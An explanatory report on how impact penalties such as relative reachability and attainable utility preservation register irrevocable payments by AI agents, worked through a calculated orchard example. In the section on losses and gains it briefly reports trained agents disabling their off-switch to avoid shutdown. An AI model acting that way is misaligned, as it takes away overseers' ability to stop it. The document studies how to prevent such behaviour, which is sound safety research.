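# How impact penalties register irrevocable payments by AI agents

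## What an impact penalty measures, and what an irrevocable payment is

An impact penalty is an amount subtracted from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world, or its own options, relative to a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. Researchers developed these penalties for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. They are meant to discourage damage that nobody thought to forbid. For example, a robot rewarded for crossing a room loses nothing by knocking over a vase on the way, unless its reward also includes a penalty for breaking the vase.

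Agents now also spend money. *A402* (2026), which proposes a more secure way for agents to pay, reports that the payment protocol x402 processed more than 100 million payments worth $24 million within seven months of its launch in May 2025. Many agent payments are final, meaning they cannot be reversed. Impact penalties are meant to discourage irreversible change, but final payments are harder for them to handle than one might expect, because the money passes to someone who will use it.

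### States, values and doing nothing

The theory treats the agent's world as a sequence of time steps. At each step the world is in some state, which is a description of everything relevant about it. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a next state (perhaps partly by chance), and the agent receives a numerical reward. Designers also choose a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A reward k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, so with γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its weight and one a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent.

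The value of a state, for a given reward function, is the discounted total reward an agent could collect from that state onward if it acted as well as possible. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) also calls this quantity attainable utility. The reward function need not be the agent's actual task, so one can calculate what a state would be worth to an agent that wanted only to paint walls red. Auxiliary rewards are reward functions that the agent does not pursue and that are used only to measure how its options change.

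Most impact penalties also need a no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes a no-op that has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Such a no-op is easy to define in a gridworld, a simulated board of squares on which a program moves, but awkward for a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. Payments are a fairly simple case, since doing nothing ordinarily means that no money goes out, unless a standing order is already running.

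With these pieces the general form of the penalty is short:

total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state; baseline)

The baseline is the state with which the actual state is compared. It might be the agent's starting state, or the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted or had skipped only its latest action. The deviation measure, d, turns the difference between the two states into a number. Relative reachability (RR) averages how much harder each state has become to reach, while attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how far attainable utility has shifted over a set of auxiliary rewards. The factor β sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task; some papers write it λ or μ.

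Krakovna and colleagues give two examples of irreversible acts that show what β is for. An agent going from one point to another could break a vase by taking the shortest path, and an agent making an omelette must break some eggs. Suppose the shortcut gains 1 unit of reward, the omelette gains 50, and the penalty for either breakage is 5 after multiplication by β. The first agent walks around the vase and the second breaks the eggs, as the designer wanted. A flat ban on irreversible acts would have ruled out the omelette however large its reward.

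An agent asked to settle a bill will do so if the task reward exceeds the penalty, but it will also make a payment nobody wanted if the reward for that is large enough. The factor β is therefore hard to set. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best on a score that included safety and that the agent never observed. Such a score is seldom available outside a test environment. When Turner and colleagues raised their version of the factor far enough, the trained agent stopped moving.

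### Why penalties, and how the idea developed

Impact penalties are usually motivated by the fact that reward functions leave things out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. Designers can penalise breaking a vase if they think of it, but they can't anticipate every similar object in the world. The paper suggests penalising change itself, because random disruption tends to be bad when the existing state may already reflect what people want. It is clear that this is a proxy for avoiding harm to other people's interests, and that a side effect everyone likes needs no avoiding. Gifts of money are an obvious case where a penalty on change can fail to track harm.

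*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) adds a reason that applies more directly to payments. Designers can correct a bad reward function once they see the agent misbehave, but the correction doesn't help if the agent has already broken the equipment that the corrected task requires. Money is like that equipment because many tasks require it. An agent that has spent its whole budget on the wrong supplier cannot pay the right one after somebody fixes its instructions.

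The early proposals measured changes in the world itself. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) gave the AI the utility U = u − μR, where u is its goal and R grows with the difference between the world in which the AI is turned on and the world in which it stays off. To give the AI a real chance of staying off, they imagined its activation signal passing along a wire through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it. One candidate for R compares the two worlds across millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They also considered effects that pass through another person's decision. If an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter and its choice of apricots over biscuits tips a tied election, they would not count the impact as high, because any number of small things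 could have swung the result and they think a change should count only if one could have predicted it beforehand.

Krakovna and colleagues then split the penalty into a baseline and a deviation measure, and measured which states the agent can still reach instead of the state of the world. Their test worlds contained a box that can get stuck in a corner, a vase on a conveyor belt, a dish of sushi on its way to a customer, and an off-switch.

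Alexander Turner's post *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) went further and gave a reason not to define impact as "effects on the world". An agent penalized for every effect has an incentive to stop other people from causing any. If it can distinguish its own effects from theirs and is penalized only for its own, it has an incentive "to get the other agents to do its dirty work". Turner instead defined impact as change in attainable utility. In principle this could mean the goals that humanity can attain, but that is complicated to compute, so Turner used the agent's own attainable utilities as a proxy. This choice has large consequences once the agent can hand things to other people, because they may be able to do what the agent no longer can.

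In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to make agents avoid side effects in small gridworlds. The 2020 paper used a single auxiliary reward in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states built on Conway's Game of Life. With default settings, the agent collected 98 per cent of the reward of an unpenalised agent and caused just over half as many side effects. These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about which side effects people mind. However, they concern damage that the agent does by its own movements, and none of these environments contains a payment.

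Later work has mostly examined the design choices. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discussed the baseline, deviation measure and scale separately and concluded that all three still posed open problems. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said it was probably impossible to build a useful impact measure without considering what humans want. By 2026, researchers were also applying the idea to language-model agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaced attainable utilities with scores from weaker overseers, and *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on favours between agents that harm an absent team.

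### Payments that can come back

An irrevocable payment is a transfer of money that the payer, acting alone, cannot later take back. A refundable payment is one that the payer can recall until the recipient spends it. If a seller returns the money out of goodwill, the payment was still irrevocable, because the return depended on the seller's choice.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) similarly classifies the actions of language-model agents by how far a later action can undo them. A settled financial transaction is one of its examples of an irreversible action. Booking a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee belongs to a milder class, called compensable. No later action can restore the earlier state exactly, but one can produce an acceptable state.

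Existing payment systems for agents offer roughly both kinds of payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of AI agents on public blockchains, describes direct settlement, in which the payer's digital dollars go straight to the recipient, and escrow settlement, in which a contract holds them and releases them later. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) explains that a payment in the basic x402 scheme is irreversible once executed, and any refund is a separate transfer. The paper's own design uses escrow. The contract holds a buyer's money for a limited time, an operator can cancel the hold, and the buyer can reclaim the money without help once the hold expires. After the seller has been paid, a refund must go through the operator before a deadline. Real payments can therefore start out partly refundable and become irrevocable, whereas the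 definition above assumes a payer who can recall the money at any moment before it is spent.

Getting the money back undoes only part of a payment. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) count an agent's action as exactly restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A payment to an outsider fails the last condition as soon as it arrives. The recipient may also act on it. If a contractor turns away other work after receiving a deposit, a refund does not bring that work back. Waghmare and Sufi warn that the existence of a refund operation does not show that all the consequences are bounded.

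### Two channels

Unlike a broken vase, which is lost to everybody, money that an agent gives away is lost to the agent and gained by someone else. The payment has consequences through two channels. In the payer channel, the agent immediately loses the ability to use the money. In the recipient channel, the recipient changes the world later by spending it.

Relative reachability and AUP fit the payer channel well. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call such measures indexical, meaning that they measure differences in what the agent itself can attain. Having less money to spend is one such difference. These measures count the recipient's later act only to the extent that it changes what the agent could still bring about, and only if the calculation extends far enough ahead to include it.

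The closest thing to an irrevocable payment in the published experiments is a vase on a conveyor belt. An agent puts the vase on the belt, where it is still whole at the next step but breaks two steps later, when it reaches the end. Comparing states immediately after the action therefore misses the damage. To catch it, Krakovna and colleagues add inaction rollouts, which simulate what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state on. But a conveyor belt runs at a fixed speed towards a known end, while the effects of a payment depend on what the recipient decides to do with the money.

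### The orchard example

This report uses a small example of its own to calculate the penalties from their published definitions.

In state H, an agent holds a sum of money and an orchard stands nearby. The agent can do nothing, which leaves the world in H, or it can pay a recipient who wants the land cleared. Payment leads to state P10, in which the recipient holds the money, the orchard still stands, and ten steps remain before the felling. Whatever the agent does next, the world moves through P9, P8, and so on to P1, and then to D, in which the orchard is permanently gone. The payment is irrevocable, and the recipient never changes their mind.

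Three auxiliary rewards measure the agent's options. At each step, "purse" is 1 if the agent holds the money, "standing" is 1 if the orchard stands, and "felled" is 1 if it does not. Otherwise, each reward is 0. The discount factor γ is 0.99. Each value includes the reward of the present state and is multiplied by 1 − γ. This scaling makes a reward of 1 at every step forever worth 1 instead of 100, so every value lies between 0 and 1.

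| State | Who holds the money | Orchard | Purse | Standing | Felled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | agent | standing | 1 | 1 | 0.895 |
| P10 | recipient | standing | 0 | 0.096 | 0.904 |
| P1 | recipient | standing | 0 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| D | recipient has spent it | felled | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entries for H assume the best plan for each goal separately. For "purse" and "standing", that plan is to keep the money forever. For "felled", it is to pay immediately, and the first reward then arrives eleven steps later, so the entry is 0.99¹¹, or 0.895. From P10, the agent's choices no longer affect the outcome. "Standing" gives reward for ten more steps, worth 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 0.096, and "felled" gives reward on every step after that, worth 0.904.

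A refundable version adds one action, which lets the agent recall the money in any state between P10 and P1 and returns the world to H. In D the recipient has spent the money on the felling, so the agent can no longer recall it.

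## The payer's lost money

When the agent in the orchard example pays, its balance drops before anything else changes. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both penalize this loss. The size of the penalty depends heavily on choices the designer makes before any payment, above all which auxiliary rewards to use.

### The formulas

Relative reachability starts from a number for how easily an agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

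R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and max means that the agent takes the best route. A state the agent already occupies has reachability 1, a state it can never get to has 0, and with γ = 0.99 a state ten steps away has 0.904. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

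In this formula, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline, the sum runs over every state y, and |S| is the number of states. If a state has become easier to reach, its term is 0, so gains never offset losses. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, and it assigns the maximum penalty of 1 to every irreversible act. Under that measure, an irrevocable payment of one cent would get the same penalty as an irrevocable payment of a fortune. Krakovna and colleagues introduced the average to avoid this insensitivity to size.

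The attainable-utility measure has the same shape, with auxiliary rewards in place of states:

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/|ℛ|) Σ |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|

V_r(s) is the value of state s for auxiliary reward r, and |ℛ| is the number of rewards in the designer's set ℛ. The absolute value means that a rise counts as much as a fall. Both measures have the form Σ w f(V(s′) − V(s)), where the designer chooses the things to value, a weight w for each, and a function f to apply to the difference. The designer can combine these choices freely, for example by computing relative reachability with absolute differences.

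In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues write the penalty for an action instead of a state:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

total reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Q_i(s, a) is the attainable utility for auxiliary reward i if the agent takes action a in state s and afterwards acts as well as possible for that reward. The symbol ∅ is the no-op and R is the task reward. The factor λ plays the same role as β in the general form, and Turner and colleagues suggest reading it, loosely, as how far the designer suspects the task reward of being wrong. The units of a reward are arbitrary, so doubling every auxiliary reward doubles PENALTY without changing what the agent can do. Dividing by SCALE cancels the doubling. The designer can also divide by the penalty for some mild action, which expresses PENALTY as a multiple of that action's penalty.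 In their 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues leave SCALE out and take a plain average, so λ also has to account for the units.

### Why losing money lowers attainable utility

A payment affects the results of these formulas only by changing what the agent can do afterwards. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), argues that gaining power and resources is the best way to serve most objectives. Conversely, losing money lowers the value for every auxiliary reward that depends on something the money could have bought. Turner calls this opportunity cost.

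The formulas measure attainable utility, which Turner illustrates as how many more dollars one could get within a year by acting optimally, in contrast to "how many dollars I have". An agent that gives away 100 dollars and can earn them back by the evening has lost hardly any attainable utility. The payer in the orchard example has no income, so "purse" falls from 1 to 0. If it could earn the same sum again in 50 steps, "purse" after the payment would be worth 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605, and the fall would be only 0.395. The payment would still be irrevocable, and the recipient would still fell the orchard. This part of the penalty therefore measures how hard the money is to replace, and the payment's finality affects it only so far as replacement is slow.

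Turner also proved a theorem called "no free attainable utility". It states that if an action changes how well the agent could do at its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes how well the agent could do at some other goal. This might seem to guarantee a penalty for every payment worth making. In the proof, a goal gives scores to histories of actions and observations. Suppose an action raises the score that the agent can attain on its own goal. The agent can choose its later actions freely in any case, so the gain must come from making some high-scoring observation more likely. The agent can then also do better at any other goal that gives this observation a high score, and at least one such goal exists. The same argument applies when an action lowers the attainable score.

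So an agent that pays because the payment helps with its task must change at least one other attainable utility. But the theorem guarantees less than its name suggests, because it sets no minimum size for that change, and the other goal can be a trivial variant, such as the agent's own goal with every score halved. It also covers all computable goals, whereas a real designer supplies only a handful, so a payment can satisfy the theorem and leave the attainable utility of every goal on the designer's list unchanged.

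### The charge for the orchard payment

The orchard figures are new calculations from the published formulas, not experimental results. The baseline is H and the actual state is P10. "Purse" falls by 1, and "Standing" falls by 0.904, from 1 to 0.096. "Felled" rises by 0.009 because the felling comes one step sooner if the agent pays now than if it waits a step. The attainable-utility measure averages the three changes, giving a penalty of 0.638 out of a possible 1.

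AUP's own formula gives a similar result. Q-values discount the value of the next state, which multiplies each change by 0.99, so PENALTY is 1.894. SCALE is 2.886, and the ratio is 0.656. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the episode and took every auxiliary value to zero, which makes the ratio exactly 1. The scaled penalty for giving the money away is therefore about two thirds of the penalty for losing the ability to do anything at all. With their default λ of 0.67, the payment lowers the agent's reward by 0.44.

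Suppose the task gives a reward of 0.5 for making the payment and nothing afterwards. The agent then pays if λ is below 0.76 and doesn't if it is above. Lindner and colleagues warn about this kind of abrupt change. If a designer lowers λ step by step until the agent does something useful, the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing harm. Overman and Bayati say AUP's main limitations include having no principled way to choose λ, having to work out the best behaviour for every auxiliary reward, and having no guarantee about how often the agent will cause violations.

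*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids λ by ranking an AUP-style penalty above the task. This seems too strict for payments. If "purse" is among the auxiliary rewards, doing nothing always has a lower penalty than paying, so the agent would pay a bill only when something ranked above the penalty, such as a person's command, required it.

A refundable payment should draw a much smaller penalty than an irrevocable one, and it does. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move between two states with certainty in at most k steps each way, the attainable utility of any auxiliary reward with values between 0 and 1 differs between those states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). In the orchard example's units, the limit for a payment that takes one step to make and one step to recall is 0.01 per auxiliary reward. The actual changes are 0.01 for "purse", 0 for "standing"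 and 0.009 for "felled", an average of 0.006. The penalty for the irrevocable payment is about 100 times as large.

Relative reachability gives a smaller penalty for the irrevocable payment. The example has twelve states: H, P10 through P1, and D. From P10 the agent will pass through every state except H, and it reaches each one sooner than it could have from H. Only H becomes unreachable, so the penalty is 1/12, or 0.083, if one compares the states right after the payment without inaction rollouts.

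That figure depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If the countdown to the felling lasted 100 steps, there would be 102 states and the penalty for the same gift would be 0.010. Krakovna and colleagues suggest averaging over a few representative states in larger worlds, where comparing every pair of states takes too much computation. With H, P10 and D as the representatives, the penalty would be 0.333. A reviewer of the SafeLife paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, considered it an advantage that reachability does not depend on a choice of auxiliary rewards. In the orchard example, however, it depends on a similar choice, the choice of states.

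### Losses, gains or both

Penalizing an agent for gaining abilities may seem odd. Relative reachability counts only losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) describes a more recent penalty that averages only the negative changes compared with doing nothing for one step. Counting only losses barely changes the result for the orchard payment, giving 0.635 instead of 0.638, because nearly every change for the payer is a loss.

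Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses because of shutdown. If an agent expects to be switched off when it does nothing, avoiding shutdown raises its attainable utilities compared with the baseline, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. In tests on five small gridworlds, the full version of AUP reached the best outcome in all five, while a version that counted only losses failed in the one where the agent could disable its off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the agent's state with a world in which it had never acted. Agents trained with the losses-only version of either measure disabled the switch, and those trained with the absolute versions left it alone. They add that penalizing gains can also discourage an agent from making changes people would want.

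Counting only gains changes the penalty for payments much more. Turner later proposed this for very capable agents, along with measuring gains by the agent's own reward, arguing that catastrophes come from agents gaining power. The penalty for the orchard payment is then only 0.003, because giving money away makes an agent less powerful.

One objection to the gains-only penalty is that an act can be disastrous without making the agent more powerful. The reply is that an agent generally has no motive for such an act unless the act gives it power. Payments are a small-scale counterexample, since an agent whose task is to get the land cleared has a reason to pay and ends up poorer. A defender could answer that felling an orchard is not a catastrophe and that the penalty was never meant to prevent ordinary damage. That is fair, but a designer who worries about gifts would need another way to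 penalize them.

### A payer with 1,000 sums

Suppose now that the agent has 1,000 times the sum it pays, and let "purse" be the share of its original money that it still holds. "Purse" falls by 0.001. The other two changes are the same as before, since the recipient fells the orchard however rich the payer is. The average change is 0.305, almost all of it from "standing".

| Changes that count | Irrevocable, agent's only sum | Irrevocable, one sum of 1,000 | Refundable, agent's only sum |
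|---|---|---|---|
| Losses and gains | 0.638 | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| Losses only | 0.635 | 0.302 | 0.003 |
| Gains only | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

If "purse" were the only auxiliary reward, the charge would be 1 for the agent that gave away all its money and 0.001 for the rich agent. Choosing a mild action for SCALE does not correct the small charge. If the mild action is a gift of the same sum to somebody who leaves it in a drawer, the charge for the orchard payment is 914 times the charge for that gift with all three auxiliary rewards, but the two charges are equal with "purse" alone.

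The rich payer is probably the more realistic case, since an agent that pays a company's invoices mostly moves sums that are small next to the budget. A tiny penalty reasonably reflects the payer's own position, because an agent with 999 sums left can do nearly everything it could do with 1,000. But the orchard is still gone, and whether the penalty is noticeable or negligible depends on whether any auxiliary reward concerns the orchard.

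Under relative reachability, by contrast, the penalty stays at 0.083 for the rich payer if this one payment is the only use the agent has for its money. The payer's world still has twelve states, and the payment still puts H out of reach. Relative reachability counts a state with 1,000 sums and a state with 999 as different, however small the gap between them.

### Random auxiliary rewards and SafeLife

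In the early gridworld experiments, five random auxiliary rewards were enough, which suggested that the choice of rewards hardly matters. Turner and colleagues made each one by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. Their explanation is that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together. Otherwise, one would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards to find one that resembled a rule against side effects.

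Random rewards would also register the orchard payment. If each of the twelve states gets a random number in the same way, the payment changes attainable utility by 0.161 on average, a quarter of the figure for the three hand-picked rewards. The average is lower because about half of the random rewards favour what follows the payment over H, so the payment is no loss for them and barely changes their attainable utility.

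This works because the example has only twelve states and contains almost nothing but the agent's money and the orchard. In larger worlds, an agent cannot learn the value of a reward that assigns an unrelated number to every state. Turner and colleagues tried to get around this in their SafeLife experiments. The agent moves about a large grid on which cells live and die, sees a window of 25 by 25 cells, and can create or destroy cells next to it. Its task is to build grey cells on marked squares or to remove red ones. Fragile green patterns stand in the way, and the task reward ignores them. The researchers scored side effects by comparing where the green cells ended up with where they would have been without the agent's interference.

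The researchers produced the auxiliary reward without any human judgement about green cells. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used the resulting images to train an encoder, a network that compressed each image of the game into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to maximize this reward, then 3.9 million steps learning its real task under the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

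| Task | Side effects, as share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward, against the unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty, on any difference between the current grid and the starting one, matched or beat AUP on side effects in the three tasks without random yellow cells, though it earned less reward. In the fourth task, which has those cells, it usually earned no reward. AUP is therefore most useful where the world changes by itself, as it does for an agent in a market. The researchers evaluated the agents on the same levels they had trained on and tuned the settings on only one of the four tasks, so the percentages are rough.

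The choice of auxiliary reward mattered more than in the gridworlds. When the researchers replaced the encoder with a random projection, which uses arbitrary weights to turn the image into a number, side effects fell by 48 per cent in the task with random yellow cells but only slightly, if at all, in the others. One auxiliary reward worked well, while four or eight did worse, and the paper does not explain why.

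For payments, a more serious difficulty is that an agent may have distant effects that do not show up in its auxiliary values, a problem Turner and colleagues mention as future work. In SafeLife the damage happens next to the agent, in cells that it sees and may need, but the orchard could be on another continent. An encoder trained on a purchasing agent's account statements would produce a number that reflects the balance but not the state of the trees.

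*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) offers a more principled way to choose. An agent that can learn its true objective only after a delay should keep its ability to complete a wide range of plausible objectives. For a purchasing agent, those are the orders it might receive next week. Nearly all need money, which is a good reason to include "purse", while very few concern an orchard unless the company sells fruit.

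### The bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, has argued that no choice of this kind can avoid human preferences. In Armstrong's thought experiment, a robot has to cross a shallow pool, and at the edge stands a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The robot's fastest route would kick the bucket into the pool. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can undo this by refilling the bucket from the pool. If somebody has balanced the salts for an industrial process, undoing it is hard. If the water comes from the last bath of a husband who has since died, undoing it is impossible. The physical act is the same in each case, so whether the robot may kick the bucket depends only on what people care about. The robot can't simply avoid all irreversible actions, because almost every action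 is irreversible for some conceivable goal, and it would end up doing almost nothing.

One partial reply needs no human input. When something useful is lost, attainable utility falls by roughly the cost of replacing it, for every goal it was useful for. Losing an expensive salt mixture with many uses would therefore incur a larger penalty than losing a cheap one. This works well for money, since nobody minds which banknotes they get back. It does not work for the bath water, which is useless for almost every goal, and it would work for the orchard only to the extent that the trees were useful for the agent's own auxiliary goals.

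Krakovna answered Armstrong by distinguishing two kinds of weight. The weight on the whole penalty expresses how much the bucket matters compared with the task, so a robot on its way to put out a fire should have a low one. Weights on particular states or auxiliary rewards express how much the contents matter in themselves, and the designer might infer these from how people have already arranged the world. Krakovna again accepted, and Armstrong agreed, that an impact measure may draw on human values, provided it needs less information about them than fully learning them would.

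The orchard example shows how much depends on such weights. If the land is instead bare, and the recipient will plant a permanent orchard there ten steps after receiving the money, "purse" falls by 1, the reward for bare land falls by 0.904, and "standing" rises by 0.009. The penalty is 0.638, the same as for felling. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar failure in a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of its waste. The penalty steers the plant towards the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction gives off only harmless oxygen.

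If the designer sets the weight on bare land to zero and averages the other two rewards, the penalty is 0.952 for felling the orchard and 0.505 for planting one. The remaining penalty for planting comes almost entirely from the lost money, and it shrinks to 0.005 for an agent with 1,000 sums. The weights then work as Krakovna intended, but only because the designer thought of orchards beforehand. Lindner and colleagues consider how to specify such values an open question, since value functions that have to cover every state are themselves easy to get wrong.

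## What the recipient does later

When the agent makes an irrevocable payment, the penalty computed at that moment includes the later felling of the orchard if the agent's model of the world predicts it, even though the trees will stand for ten more steps. This is because attainable utility accounts for future outcomes, so the value of "standing" drops from 1 to 0.096 as soon as the agent pays, and the penalty includes that drop. The felling itself adds no further penalty, and none is needed because the loss has already been counted.

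The size of the penalty depends heavily on how far the agent's model follows the payment, though. An agent that follows it only as far as the recipient's bank account would compute no change in "standing", and for an agent with 1,000 sums that leaves a penalty close to zero. A better forecaster therefore receives a larger penalty for the same gift. Lindner and colleagues worry about the opposite extreme, in which an agent that can predict the detailed consequences of its actions finds that nearly everything it does changes something, and may end up doing nothing. They don't want to make agents worse at prediction, since agents need it to avoid side effects, so they conclude that a very good forecaster needs a more intelligent penalty.

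### How much a delay takes off

Suppose the felling comes n steps after the payment has gone through. "Standing" is then worth 1 − γⁿ, compared with 1 if the agent keeps its money, so the loss is γⁿ. These figures, like the others for the orchard, are new calculations from the published formulas, with γ = 0.99 and without rollouts:

| Steps until the felling | Loss on "standing" | Rise in "felled" | Average penalty, agent's only sum | Average penalty, one sum of 1,000 |
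|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.009 | 0.638 | 0.305 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.004 | 0.457 | 0.124 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.336 | 0.003 |

"Felled" barely changes at any delay, because paying now brings the felling forward by only one step, which is worth 0.01 × γⁿ. Attainable utility measures what the agent can bring about, and an agent that pays for a felling uses an ability it already had.

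The penalty for the agent with only one sum never falls below a third, because the lost money counts in full no matter how late the recipient acts. The rich agent's penalty comes almost entirely from the orchard and has nearly vanished at 500 steps.

At γ = 0.99 the loss on "standing" halves every 69 steps. That is a little over an hour for an agent that acts once a minute, and more than two months for one that acts once a day. This rarely matters in gridworlds, where episodes end within a few dozen steps, but it matters for a purchasing agent because a building contract or a year's wages takes months to have its effects.

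Raising γ helps. An orchard felled after 500 steps contributes a loss of 0.606 when γ is 0.999, compared with 0.135 when γ is 0.996. But Turner and colleagues found that results in one of their gridworlds were best near γ = 0.996 and got worse as γ approached 1, because the agent then needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values. When γ is low, the auxiliary values depend mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so the agent incurs a substantial penalty just for moving about.

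Discounting distant effects is defensible when somebody may have time to prevent them or when the forecast may be wrong. Neither condition holds for the orchard, where the recipient never changes their mind and the agent's forecast is correct. The discount also favours paying, because the task reward arrives at once while the damage comes later. If two contractors offer to clear the same land, the penalty gives the agent a reason to hire the one who will start later.

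### A vase on a conveyor belt

Attainable utility is calculated by assuming that the agent will act as well as possible for each auxiliary reward. This assumption is harmless when the agent has no choices left, as in the irrevocable version of the orchard example, but it causes problems when the agent could still prevent the damage and won't.

Krakovna and colleagues' example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt shows how a penalty can miss a delayed effect. Right after the action, an agent trying to keep the vase intact could still take it off the belt, so the value of having an intact vase has hardly dropped. At the next step, the penalty compares the agent's new action with doing nothing for one step, and the vase stays on the belt in both cases. When the vase finally breaks, it would also have broken if the agent had done nothing at that step. The penalty is therefore small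 at every step, even though the agent caused the vase to break.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives another example, a vase that the agent drops from a high-rise building. By the time the vase reaches the ground, its breaking is the default outcome. The belt and the high-rise pose the same problem for a penalty that compares the two states as they look now, but they differ for a penalty on attainable utility, because an agent usually can't catch a vase it has already dropped. An irrevocable payment is like the dropped vase, and a refundable payment is like the vase on the belt.

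With inaction rollouts, Krakovna and colleagues replace each value by a rollout value:

RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ V_x(s_k)

Here s₀ is the state s, s₁ is the state one step later if the agent does nothing, and so on without end. V_x is the value for source x, which can be an auxiliary reward or, for relative reachability, a state to be reached. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so RV is a weighted average of the values along the path. If nothing changes while the agent waits, RV equals V. The penalty compares the rollout value of the actual state with that of the baseline.

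The paper also gives a recursive formula for this sum, but the formula is wrong because it multiplies the future term by an extra 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, it would give the next state a hundredth of its proper weight. The correct recursion is RV(s) = (1 − γ)V(s) + γRV(next state).

The irrevocable payment is a useful first case. If the agent keeps its money and does nothing, the world stays in H, and the rollout values are the ordinary ones: 1 for "purse", 1 for "standing" and 0.895 for "felled". After the payment, the rollout passes through P10, P9 and so on to D, where it stays. "Purse" is 0 all the way. "Standing" is worth 1 − γ¹⁰ in P10, 1 − γ⁹ in P9, and so on down to 0 in D. The weighted average of these is

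1 − γ¹⁰ − 10(1 − γ)γ¹⁰ = 0.005

The rollout value of "felled" is the remainder, 0.995. The three changes are 1, 0.995 and 0.099, so the penalty is their average, 0.698, compared with 0.638 without rollouts. The rollouts add little because the ordinary values already accounted for the felling.

Relative reachability changes far more. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna described the simplest version of the measure as undiscounted, meaning that a state counts as reachable however long it takes to get there. With that version, only H is unreachable right after the payment, which gives the same 0.083 as before. During the rollout, though, the countdown states become unreachable one by one as the world passes them. P10 is reachable only at the first step of the rollout, so it loses γ, or 0.990. P9 loses γ², and P1 loses γ¹⁰. H loses 1, D loses nothing, and the average loss over the twelve states is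 0.872.

Most of that penalty comes from the loss of states such as "seven steps until the felling", which hardly anybody would want to preserve. If the recipient spent ten steps walking to a drawer and then left the money in it, the twelve states would have the same structure and the penalty would also be 0.872. The rollouts make relative reachability register a long irreversible sequence, but they don't help it distinguish felling an orchard from leaving money in a drawer.

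### A refundable payment that nobody recalls

The agent could instead make a refundable payment and never recall it. The recall window closes after ten steps, and the recipient cuts down the orchard on the same day as before.

Right after the payment, the attainable-utility penalty is the same 0.006 as in the earlier comparison, because the agent could still get its money back one step later. Undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of 0 because every state is still reachable.

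With rollouts, the values stay high only for the ten steps in which the agent could act, then drop. "Purse" is worth 0.99 until the window closes, so its rollout value is 0.99 × (1 − γ¹⁰), or 0.095, a loss of 0.905. "Standing" gets 1 − γ¹⁰, or 0.096, a loss of 0.904. "Felled" rises by 0.099, as it does for the irrevocable payment. The average absolute change is 0.636. For relative reachability, every state except D is reachable for ten steps and unreachable afterwards, so eleven of the twelve states lose γ¹⁰, and the average loss across all twelve is 0.829.

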